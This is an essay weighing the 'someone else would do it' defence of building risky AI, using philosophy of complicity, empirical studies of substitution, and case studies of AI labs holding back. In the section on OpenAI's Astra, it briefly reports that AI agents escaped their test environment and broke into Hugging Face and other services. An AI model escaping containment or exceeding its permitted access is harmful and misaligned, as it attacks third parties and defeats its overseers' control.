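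*If you want to do the most good*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford, objects that replaceability alone could be used to justify anything. Drug lords, for example, have built schools and clinics and thought of themselves as benefactors. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that replaceability doesn't excuse a hit man, because the act itself violates someone's rights. But he suggested it is reasonable to ask what difference one person makes when harm comes indirectly, through a system in which many people take part.

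### Whether AI work can meet the condition

AI work is like Sophie's job in one respect. If the danger is that AI kills everyone, everyone bears the risk and benefits from whatever lowers it. Suppose a company's project carries an 8 percent chance of catastrophe and its rival's would carry 10 percent. If the rival would otherwise certainly go ahead, and just as soon, the company lowers everyone's risk by two percentage points by taking the rival's place, and no supposed victim can complain of being worse off.

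But this argument works only if the company takes the rival's place, as Sophie takes another engineer's. A lab that builds a dangerous system doesn't usually stop its rivals from building theirs. If both projects go ahead and their risks are independent, the total risk is about 17 percent.

The poor would all want Sophie to take the job because none of them risks being worse off if she does. When a company builds dangerous AI, the people affected nearly always run some risk of being worse off. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival would have given up, there is a 10 percent chance that the company creates a danger nobody would otherwise have faced. The company can at most offer people a lower risk on average, and with these figures it can do so only if substitution is more than 80 percent likely. If substitution is less likely than that, they have good reason to object.

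People may also disagree about timing. Someone who is dying may want AI sooner, in the hope of a cure, while the parent of a small child may prefer to wait. Better information would not necessarily lead people to agree. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and agreed about the danger, but one left and the other stayed.

MacAskill's condition about side effects is easier to apply, because AI companies don't intend a catastrophe. But under that condition, a worker who does no less harm than her substitute must produce a benefit that far exceeds the harm, and her donations are unlikely to do so. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill later co-wrote, estimates that giving $50,000 a year to an effective malaria charity saves about seven lives a year. In a world of eight billion people, raising the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million causes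 80 deaths in expectation. She would have to give $50,000 a year for more than eleven years to save as many people.

### The hitman and the accomplice

In its 2015 retraction, 80,000 Hours gave a counterexample to the argument that being replaceable makes an act permissible. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for you to shoot the victim first. The victim loses almost nothing, because the hitman would certainly have killed them a moment later, but most moral theories that don't look only at consequences forbid shooting them.

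Jim also kills someone who is about to die, but he saves nineteen others by doing it, and the captives want him to. Shooting the hitman's victim helps nobody. The hitman example therefore counts most strongly against the weak form of the argument, in which the substitute would do the same harm as I would.

It is harder to apply to a risk. Imagine that a man is about to fire a revolver at a stranger. Two of its six chambers are loaded, and he will stop only if you fire at her instead with one chamber loaded. By firing you cut her chance of dying from one in three to one in six, and she might well ask you to do it. If he too had loaded only one chamber, you would be shooting at her without reducing her risk. A developer who relies on the strong form is claiming to impose a smaller risk than its replacement would, and owes the people at risk some evidence of that. Even then, some would say that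 nobody may fire without her permission, and AI companies have not asked the public for permission.

Philosophers of complicity, or involvement in wrongs that others commit, deny that a person must make a difference to share the blame. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, sets out two common assumptions that Kutz questions: that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. When enough people act together, each can truthfully deny having made a difference or having had control, so under these assumptions nobody is accountable for the result.

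In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden. He holds every airman accountable for the firestorm, even if the city would have burned just as fiercely with one plane fewer, because each intentionally did his part in what the group was doing.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin judge complicity more by causal contribution than by intention. If four marksmen shoot a prisoner and any one of their bullets would have killed him, none of them made the difference. But each shot was "potentially essential", because it would have been needed if the other guns had jammed. For Lepora and Goodin, a person is complicit only if they contribute voluntarily and know, or are at fault for not knowing, that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad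 the wrong is, how responsible they are for contributing, how much they contribute and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

On either account, an engineer can't escape responsibility by saying that someone else would take the job, because that person has contributed nothing. This claim is about the blame she deserves, not the blame ordinary people would actually give her. But she can be an accomplice only if the company is doing something wrong. If the company is right to build the system because a more reckless rival otherwise would, she isn't complicit in any wrong. Her defence then depends on the company's replaceability argument, so she has to judge that argument as well as her own.

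Complicity doesn't settle what she should do, either. Lepora and Goodin, drawing on experience of emergency medical work in conflict zones, argue that contributing to wrongdoing is still wrong in itself but may be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

### What the two sides can agree on

Consequentialists accept the replaceability argument once they have counted all the effects, and they think its strong form can create a duty. They would say that George ought to take the job, not merely that he may. People who believe in rights reject the argument for acts like the hitman's, but can accept it for some indirect harms. Williams rejects it where it would require someone to give up a commitment central to their life. Theorists of complicity let it count towards what I should do, but not as proof that I am innocent.

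None of these views has majority support among philosophers. In a survey of 931 philosophers that 80,000 Hours cites, about 24 percent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 26 percent towards deontology, which bases ethics on duties and rights, and 18 percent towards virtue ethics. 80,000 Hours takes this disagreement as a reason for caution, even for people who think that only consequences matter. It later advised people to avoid seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even if they expect that someone else would do the job.

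It allows exceptions and gives rough figures for them. If the benefits are about 100 times the harms, most people would accept that they outweigh a violation of someone's rights, though some would accept 10 times and others would want more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. For AI, the answer depends on what counts as the harm. Suppose a company imposes an 8 percent risk and thereby prevents a rival that would certainly have imposed 10 percent. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, the company has done no harm. But if the whole 8 percent counts as harm, the benefit of preventing the 10 percent risk is only 1.25 times the harm, well below the lowest figure of two.

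Consequentialists and their critics both admire Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. If he had run them as well as anyone else and saved nobody, he could not have defended his work on those grounds. Both sides can therefore agree that a person who takes a harmful job because someone worse would otherwise take it has to do the job differently from that substitute, and has to stop if there is no longer a worse substitute.

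## Evidence on substitution from jobs, science and markets

In a few fields, economists have measured something close to p, the substitution probability. To do this, they need an event, such as a lottery or a sudden death, that adds or removes one actor for reasons unrelated to how attractive the work was. Without such an event, they can't tell whether others responded to the change or would have acted anyway.

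### Jobs

In 2007 the French government began paying private agencies to give intensive counselling to young graduates who had gone at least six months without stable work. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, tested whether this created employment or only moved jobs from one graduate to another. They randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers the agencies would invite in each of 235 local labour markets at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, then randomly chose which individuals to invite. Nearly 30,000 people took part.

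The double draw allowed invited jobseekers to be compared both with uninvited ones in the same area and with jobseekers in areas where the agencies invited nobody. An ordinary trial would have made only the first comparison. J-PAL, a research network whose members ran the experiment, reports that after eight months the invited were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than their uninvited neighbours. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have it than people in areas without the programme. The programme therefore raised the invited jobseekers' own chances of long-term work by only about 0.4 points, and most of the gap between the two groups came from the harm to their neighbours. Where competition for jobs was strongest, the neighbours' chances fell by 7.7 points. After twelve months the invited were no more likely to have long-term work than their neighbours.

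This suggests that p is high when many similar people compete for a few openings, since most of the jobs that graduates got through counselling would otherwise have gone to other graduates. Dividing 2.1 by 2.5 to get a p of 84 percent would be a mistake, because only 35 percent of invited graduates enrolled, and those who didn't could lose jobs to those who did, which lowers the average for the whole invited group. The graduates were also close substitutes for one another, so the finding may not apply when an employer is hiring from a pool of a few dozen specialists.

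Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied substitution from the employer's side. They used German social security records to identify about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at firms with fewer than 30 employees, and compared these firms with similar ones where nobody had died. They excluded workers who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, so that few firms could have prepared for the loss.

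Firms were short 0.34 workers on average a year after the death and 0.12 the following year, after which the gap was too small to detect. Some of the workers who died would have changed jobs anyway, so the death itself reduced the average firm's workforce by 0.87 workers in the first year, and firms made up about 60 percent of that. Over the two years, a firm lost roughly half a year of one person's work. For someone thinking of resigning from an ordinary job, that would mean a p close to 1 and a short delay.

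But replacing people was expensive. Jäger and colleagues estimate the cost at between 65 and 278 percent of the dead worker's annual salary, and it was higher where few people nearby had the same skills. Firms also raised the pay of the remaining staff by about €4,241 in total over five years, apparently to keep people who had become harder to do without. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations tended to earn less, as one would expect if their work had depended on that person, but these estimates are imprecise.

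The study probably somewhat overstates how fully workplaces replaced the employees they lost. It follows only workplaces that stayed in business, so it leaves out firms that closed after losing a key employee. It also has no data on output or revenue, so a new employee counts as a full replacement even if they were much worse at the job.

### When a leading scientist dies

Scientists aren't as interchangeable as many employees, so a field might suffer when it loses its most eminent member. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It used the wording and keywords of papers to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with about 31,000 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

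After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Within five years the increase fully offset the collaborators' decline. Most of those who filled the gap were newcomers from other fields rather than the star's established competitors. They worked on the subfield's central questions with newer ideas from elsewhere, and most of the growth came from papers that did not build on the star's own work. Much of their work was important, and the number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent.

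Azoulay and colleagues looked into why these people hadn't entered earlier, when they could have. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The stars themselves did not block them through control of money or journals, since in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review federal grant applications and only three edited journals. The effect was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent star, and newcomers were scarcer where the star's collaborators still influenced funding.

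In the formula, such a star has a negative R, because others do less of the work while she is there. People in dangerous fields like to argue that a responsible leader keeps others out, and this is some of the better evidence for that claim. But the claim holds only if the leader's presence discourages entry, and a successful company may instead show investors that the field is worth entering.

The study does not show that stars are fully replaceable. The researchers left the star's own papers out of the counts, so the counts don't show that anyone made up for those. The newcomers also did not publish more overall. Their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere, so some of the loss moved to the fields they had left. This shift is one link in the chain of displacements that Todd and Christiano described, and the study measured it.

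Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results everywhere, and two of their caveats apply to frontier AI, which is industrial research that needs expensive, specialised equipment. They expect insiders to take over instead of newcomers where research needs such equipment, and they leave open whether the findings hold for industrial research.

### How often two people find the same thing

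Another way to estimate p in science is to count how often teams independently make the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz are one of many famous pairs. But Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of such pairs shows only that duplication is possible. To find out how common it is, researchers have to look at ordinary discoveries too.

Measured rates of simultaneous discovery have usually been low. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics. About 63 percent said another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2 percent said it had happened on their current project. If they were on average halfway through those projects, the rate would be about 2.5 percent per project. Clancy calculates from disputes over who invented something first that about 0.02 percent of successful US patent applications faced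 a simultaneous rival.

The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing, they must deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it secret until the paper appears. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these deposits to identify teams that had finished the same structure without knowing about each other. Between 1999 and 2017, about 5 percent of projects (3,279 of 67,297) were in such a race. Actual duplication is higher, because this count misses rivals who were still working when the winner published.

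Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a team was to be scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. Their average guess was 27 percent, but the rate in the database was 3 percent. People who justify acting on the grounds that rivals are close behind may be overestimating their competition too. However, this evidence comes from one unusually secretive field and concerns only the few months between submission and publication.

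Even if someone else is unlikely to make a discovery within a few months, the chance can add up over decades. Clancy's calculation assumes that this chance is the same every year. At 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery within twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent. At 10 percent a year, which Clancy suggests as an illustration for important ideas, it falls to 12 percent. The table extends the calculation, and its last row shows an imagined race between close rivals.

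| Chance per year that someone else makes the discovery | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12% | 40% | 40 years |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 10 years |
| 50% | 97% | almost 100% | 2 years |

In the middle row, the claim that "someone would have found it eventually" is very probably true, but withholding the discovery would still delay it by ten years on average. The value of that delay belongs in B.

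Groups of scientists who could not easily see each other's work have sometimes come to study different things. Clancy describes research showing that during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and conferences with speakers from both sides largely ceased, the two sides' papers grew steadily less similar in subject. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The mathematician Persi Diaconis said in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and nobody he asked in America could help. He said he then consulted a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

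### Are the important discoveries inevitable?

People usually make replaceability arguments about important work, which attracts more competitors than the average paper. Clancy agrees, and cites further research by Hill and Stein on how many teams worked on each protein. Proteins that looked likely to yield highly cited papers attracted far more teams, and the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that the most important ideas have plenty of potential discoverers if people can tell in advance that they will be important. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards may go undiscovered for a very long time.

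In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) go further, arguing that breakthroughs in general are inevitable because more than one researcher or team makes them. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely displaced the earlier work they built on, so that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. In the 1930s, for example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof, Turing with an imaginary machine and Church with a system of symbols called the lambda calculus.

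This definition of the same discovery is loose, because two papers can displace the same predecessor and still give later researchers quite different tools. Li and colleagues say that Church's framework could have dominated instead of Turing's. They add that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen. Someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous method is mostly deciding how and when it arrives, so this kind of inevitability does little to settle that decision. Li and colleagues also found that a few breakthroughs have many discoverers and most have few, which is a reason not to apply one value of p to every important idea.

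*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) applies a stricter test by searching for papers that later researchers use in nearly identical ways. It lists 18,417 candidates and examines 80 that have more than 300 citations each. Although the method had selected these as likely duplicates, another team had independently made the same discovery in fewer than half of them (34). In another 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers.

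Having a rival also changes the work. Hill and Stein found that teams scooped partway through a project took 1.4 years longer to deposit their structures than teams scooped after depositing. They used the extra time to add structures and say more about what the protein does. If the winner had stayed out, these teams would probably have published the basic structure themselves, and the extra analysis might never have appeared. Competition also seems to make people hurry. Stein (2021) found that the most promising structures drew more competitors, and that teams finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. So where p is high, R may well be high too, because the rivals who would replace you are also the ones you are pushing to rush.

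### Oil left in the ground

Oil producers have their own version of the argument, that if they don't pump the oil, someone else will. Economists call the part of a production cut that other producers replace supply-side leakage. When one producer withholds oil, the price rises, which leads other producers to pump more and buyers to use less. Let S be the number of extra barrels that other producers supply when the price rises by 1 percent, and D the number of barrels that buyers give up. The price rises until the two together fill the gap, so

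leakage = S ÷ (S + D)

This has the same form as the formula for p in the labour market, with other producers in place of other workers. Suppose a company withholds 100 barrels, S is 6 and D is 4. The price has to rise by 10 percent, which leads other producers to supply 60 more barrels and buyers to use 40 fewer, so leakage is 60 percent. Leakage would be complete if buyers could not cut their use at all (D = 0), and zero if other producers were already pumping as much as they could (S = 0).

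The effect on the climate also depends on how dirty the replacement oil is. If each barrel causes one unit of emissions and other producers supply 60 barrels to replace the 100 withheld, withholding the oil saves 40 units. If the replacement barrels are 20 percent dirtier, they cause 72 units and the saving falls to 28. Withholding the oil raises emissions only if the replacement is more than 1.67 times as dirty, which is the same test as before with both R and B at zero.

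In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) estimated these effects for real oil supplies. In the version updated in March 2024, their central estimates are that withholding a barrel saves about 40 to 50 percent of the emissions from producing and using it. If the replacement oil is equally dirty, that corresponds to leakage of 50 to 60 percent, so an oil producer who says that someone else will pump the oil is about half right. But withholding oil still reduced emissions in nearly 99 percent of the 1.53 million simulations that Prest and colleagues ran with different assumptions.

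These results come from a model. Nobody can observe leakage directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the cut, according to a report from the Ivey Energy Centre in Canada. The 99 percent figure measures how well the conclusion holds up when the model's inputs change, and is weaker evidence that the model itself is right. Leakage also depends on the time frame, since within a few months other producers can do little more than run their existing wells harder, but in ten years they can drill new ones and buyers can replace their cars.

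Policy can also reduce leakage. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest, 2022) examines how combining limits on production with measures to reduce consumption can do this. A production cut raises the price and a fall in consumption lowers it, so if the two happen together and are the same size, the price stays the same and other producers have no new reason to pump more.

### Which of these conditions hold in AI

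In most of these cases a substitute appeared, but it replaced only part of what was missing, took years, or did something different. Some features of frontier AI make substitution more complete than it was in these cases, and others make it less complete.

Everyone can see that more capable models are valuable, and several companies are already trying to build them. In this respect they resemble the most popular proteins, and the chance that somebody else will reach a given level of capability over a period of years is probably close to 1. The chance may be much lower for a particular method that nobody has yet recognised as important.

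Only a few organisations can afford a frontier training run, whereas a biologist could move into the subfield of a star scientist who had died with only a modest laboratory. If one of these organisations stopped training frontier models, an existing rival would most likely take its place, so the substitute would be easy to identify.

Rivals would quickly get some of what a lab gives up. If chip makers are already selling all they can produce, chips that one lab declines to buy go to another customer, much as a training place that one doctor declines goes to the next applicant. Specialised staff are harder to replace, as the German firms found, though a researcher who leaves one lab may have the skills another needs.

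For a finished model, substitution depends largely on whether anyone else can offer the same thing. If a company withdraws a model that a rival already matches, most of its customers can switch, and leakage is close to complete. If it withholds something no rival can yet make, S is zero until one of them catches up. The same company can therefore face a p near 1 for one product and near 0 for another, at least for a year.

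The oil comparison is incomplete because rivals in a race react differently. When an oil producer cuts output, the price rises and other producers have a reason to pump more. When a competitor drops out of a race, those who remain have less reason to hurry, and Stein's results suggest that scientists with fewer competitors take longer and do better work. A lab's withdrawal could have both effects, freeing customers and chips for its rivals while easing the pressure on them to release models early. If an estimate includes only the first effect, p will be too high or B too low.

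## What happened when AI developers held back

Since 2018, AI companies have turned down military work, withheld a model or paused training on at least five publicly known occasions. A substitute appeared within hours in some cases and after months in others, and sometimes it is hard to say who the substitute was.

### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone video. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and in June the company announced that it would not renew its contract. Google executives had played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that they expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

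Other companies soon took up the Maven work. Anduril, a defence start-up, won a Maven contract later that year, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* names Microsoft and Amazon as replacements, and by December 2019 the data company Palantir was also working on Maven, according to The Next Web (2019). Google's software also stayed in use after its refusal. According to Lawfare, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work.

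So p was close to 1 for the claim that the Pentagon would get its drone software anyway. The delay is harder to judge. The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on internal documents and interviews, described a Defense Department "reeling" from Google's exit and struggling to win over Silicon Valley. The exit evidently hurt the Pentagon, though nobody has estimated the resulting delay in months. Not every later contractor was a substitute for Google, either. Lawfare dates Palantir's involvement to 2018, when Google was still under contract, so Palantir might have been involved whatever Google did.

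Whether the replacements were worse is mostly unknown, since nobody has published a comparison of how often each company's software misidentified things. There is some evidence that Palantir had fewer scruples about the work. Its founder, Peter Thiel, had called Google's withdrawal tantamount to treason, so Palantir is unlikely to withdraw for the reasons Google did.

The refusal also changed Google's policy for a while. The company promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped the promise less than seven years later. In 2026 it signed a new Pentagon AI contract. Employees objected again, but Nolan judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that they now had little leverage.

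### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had an early version of its first model, Claude, in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Amodei said in a February 2026 podcast interview, reported by NDTV, that Anthropic chose not to release Claude then because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. ChatGPT's release then started the race, and Anthropic released Claude to the public on 14 March 2023 (Willison 2026).

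Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei as saying of the decision, "Probably the world gained a few months." He added that it had a clear commercial cost.

OpenAI launched its own product rather than filling a gap Anthropic had left, and it may have launched on the same day even if Anthropic had released Claude first. Holding Claude back therefore gained at most the time between the day Anthropic would have released it and the day ChatGPT appeared. A few months is plausible, but that estimate comes from the man who made the decision, and it depends on a hypothetical release date.

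The gain from holding Claude back also depends on what rivals knew. If people at OpenAI had heard how good Claude was, they may have hurried anyway, which would make the gain smaller. If only a public launch could have shown the industry how much people wanted a chatbot, Amodei's estimate may be about right.

There is little sign that ChatGPT, the substitute, was worse than Claude would have been. Anthropic feared a race, and ChatGPT started one much as Claude would have. This is the weak form of the argument, except that the restraint also delayed the race, so what it achieved depends on B, the value of those months. They were probably worth less than if the delay had been announced in advance, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew there was extra time to use.

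### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused because it did not want them used for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons, and it let the Pentagon's deadline pass on 27 February. The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company, according to Fortune (2026). Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified systems.

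| | What Anthropic held out for | What OpenAI first agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Less than "any lawful purpose" | Any lawful purpose |
| Surveillance | An explicit bar on collecting Americans' publicly available information | No explicit bar on collecting it |
| Weapons | No use in autonomous weapons | Human responsibility for the use of force |
| Main safeguard | The wording of the contract | Existing law and technical guardrails |

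Both companies said they opposed mass surveillance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's agreement reflected principles prohibiting it, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its arrangement was safer than Anthropic's. The companies disagreed about what would enforce the limits. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's phrase and negotiated the right to build guardrails into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026), Altman, Amodei and the Pentagon's negotiator all professed concern for civil liberties but differed on whether current law protects them well enough.

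Whether the substitute was worse depends on that legal question. If the law lets the government combine publicly available data into profiles of millions of Americans, the Pentagon replaced a stricter supplier with a looser one. Written terms may also be a poor guide to conduct. According to The Decoder, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, told reporters that no leading AI company has a coherent policy on military use and that the companies keep their terms vague on purpose.

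On a simple count, this is the strongest case on record for "someone else will do it", with p near 1 and a delay of hours. But the Pentagon could do without Anthropic only because another leading company was willing to sign. Altman had publicly expressed solidarity with Anthropic a few days earlier, while OpenAI worked on its own contract. If OpenAI and Google had both refused the same terms, the Pentagon would have had to soften them or settle for a weaker model. Each company was replaceable because the others were available, as in the example of the two labs whose counterfactual shares were both zero.

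The refusal may also have changed what the substitute did. After a public backlash, in which many people uninstalled ChatGPT, OpenAI revised the contract to clarify its limits on domestic surveillance and on access by intelligence agencies. If Anthropic had quietly signed, few people would have argued about surveillance clauses. In the formula, a public refusal can lower H_sub even if p stays the same. Nobody can tell how much Anthropic's refusal contributed to the revision, and OpenAI might have negotiated the same guardrails anyway.

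### Mythos and its head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic wanted its partners to repair important software first, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits under Project Glasswing. OpenAI had tried a simpler staged release with GPT-2 in 2019.

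OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, and some commentators thought it was as capable as Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the two by combining about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which involved writing exploits. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos and because many of the tests were too easy to show a difference.

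By late July, The Decoder reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had outperformed Claude Mythos 5, the slightly stronger model that Anthropic launched in June, in a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's lead on this test lasted less than four months. The test is a narrow measure because the simulated network had no defenders fighting back.

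Unlike in 2022, other people knew about the extra time and had the means to use it. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Part of this rise came from spending, because older models given the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a code library that people had already checked very thoroughly, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. But the spending was part of the plan, and a delay is more valuable when somebody pays for the work meant to happen during it.

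Finding a security flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

Anthropic withheld access to Mythos but announced what it could do, showing every rival that such a jump in capability was possible. Withholding the model may have allowed defenders more time, but the announcement may also have given competitors a reason to hurry. The substitute, GPT-5.5, was not obviously worse. It was weaker but more widely available, and no catastrophe followed its launch.

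### OpenAI slows Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted them as it judged each one safe. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that it said had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards, as its own safety framework required.

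OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller training runs and product work continued. The new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, noted that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

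Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announced slowdown, with limits on who could use its strongest hacking tools. Five days later, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. The company had slowed some of its work while continuing other work at the frontier.

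No one visibly took OpenAI's place during its pause. Anthropic did not pause, and argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But Anthropic would have kept building models anyway, so it was not replacing OpenAI. Rivals could gain a few weeks at most, and OpenAI returned with a model that showed major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. This is mild evidence against the claim that any slowdown hands the lead to someone else, though a six-month pause would be a much harder test.

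Rivals also would not have replaced part of what OpenAI stopped. OpenAI had switched off its usual production safeguards for the test that led to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Other labs have had incidents, but if OpenAI had tested its agents more carefully, no rival would have attacked Hugging Face that July in its place. The value of p is near 0 for harm that comes from how a company runs its own experiments, however close its competitors are.

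### How far behind the followers are

If rivals are only a few months behind, people often conclude that one company's restraint can gain only that much time. Researchers measure this lag by taking a follower's model and finding how long before its release a leading model reached the same score. Most of this work covers Chinese models and open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), two groups that overlap heavily.

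The main measures come from Epoch AI, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

| Follower | What the researchers compared | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | General capability index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | General capability | About 3 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General capability index | 4 months on average |
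| DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 (CAISI) | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 (AISI) | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

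In May 2026 Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). AISI and CAISI then tested the model's hacking ability together and found it far behind the leading American systems, though ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model they compared it with. CAISI based its estimate on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error is wide. Kimi K3 would have been a close substitute for a general-purpose chatbot that a lab withheld that summer, but not for a tool for writing exploits.

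The same tests give the best available evidence that some substitutes are worse. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when asked again. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot monitor users, ban them or take the model back. An American lab therefore has evidence for H_sub when it says that a Chinese open-weight model would be easier to misuse than its own, though the follower's lower ability counts in the other direction.

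### Why a short lag does not make the leader replaceable

Replaceability depends on how long a follower would have taken without a leader ahead of it, so the follower's actual lag behind a leader doesn't measure it directly.

The measured lag between a leader and a follower doesn't show how much sooner an ability was reached because of the leader. Suppose a leader reaches some level of ability in January and a follower reaches it in May, a lag of four months. If the follower worked independently, it would have reached that level in May anyway, so the leader brought the date forward by four months. If the follower would have needed another fourteen months without the leader's example, the leader brought the date forward by eighteen months.

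The length of the delay can change the result of the test. In the earlier example, the leader would cause 80 units of harm and the follower 100. If each month of delay prevents one unit, the break-even value of p is 80 ÷ 96, or 0.83, for a four-month delay and 80 ÷ 82, or 0.98, for an eighteen-month delay.

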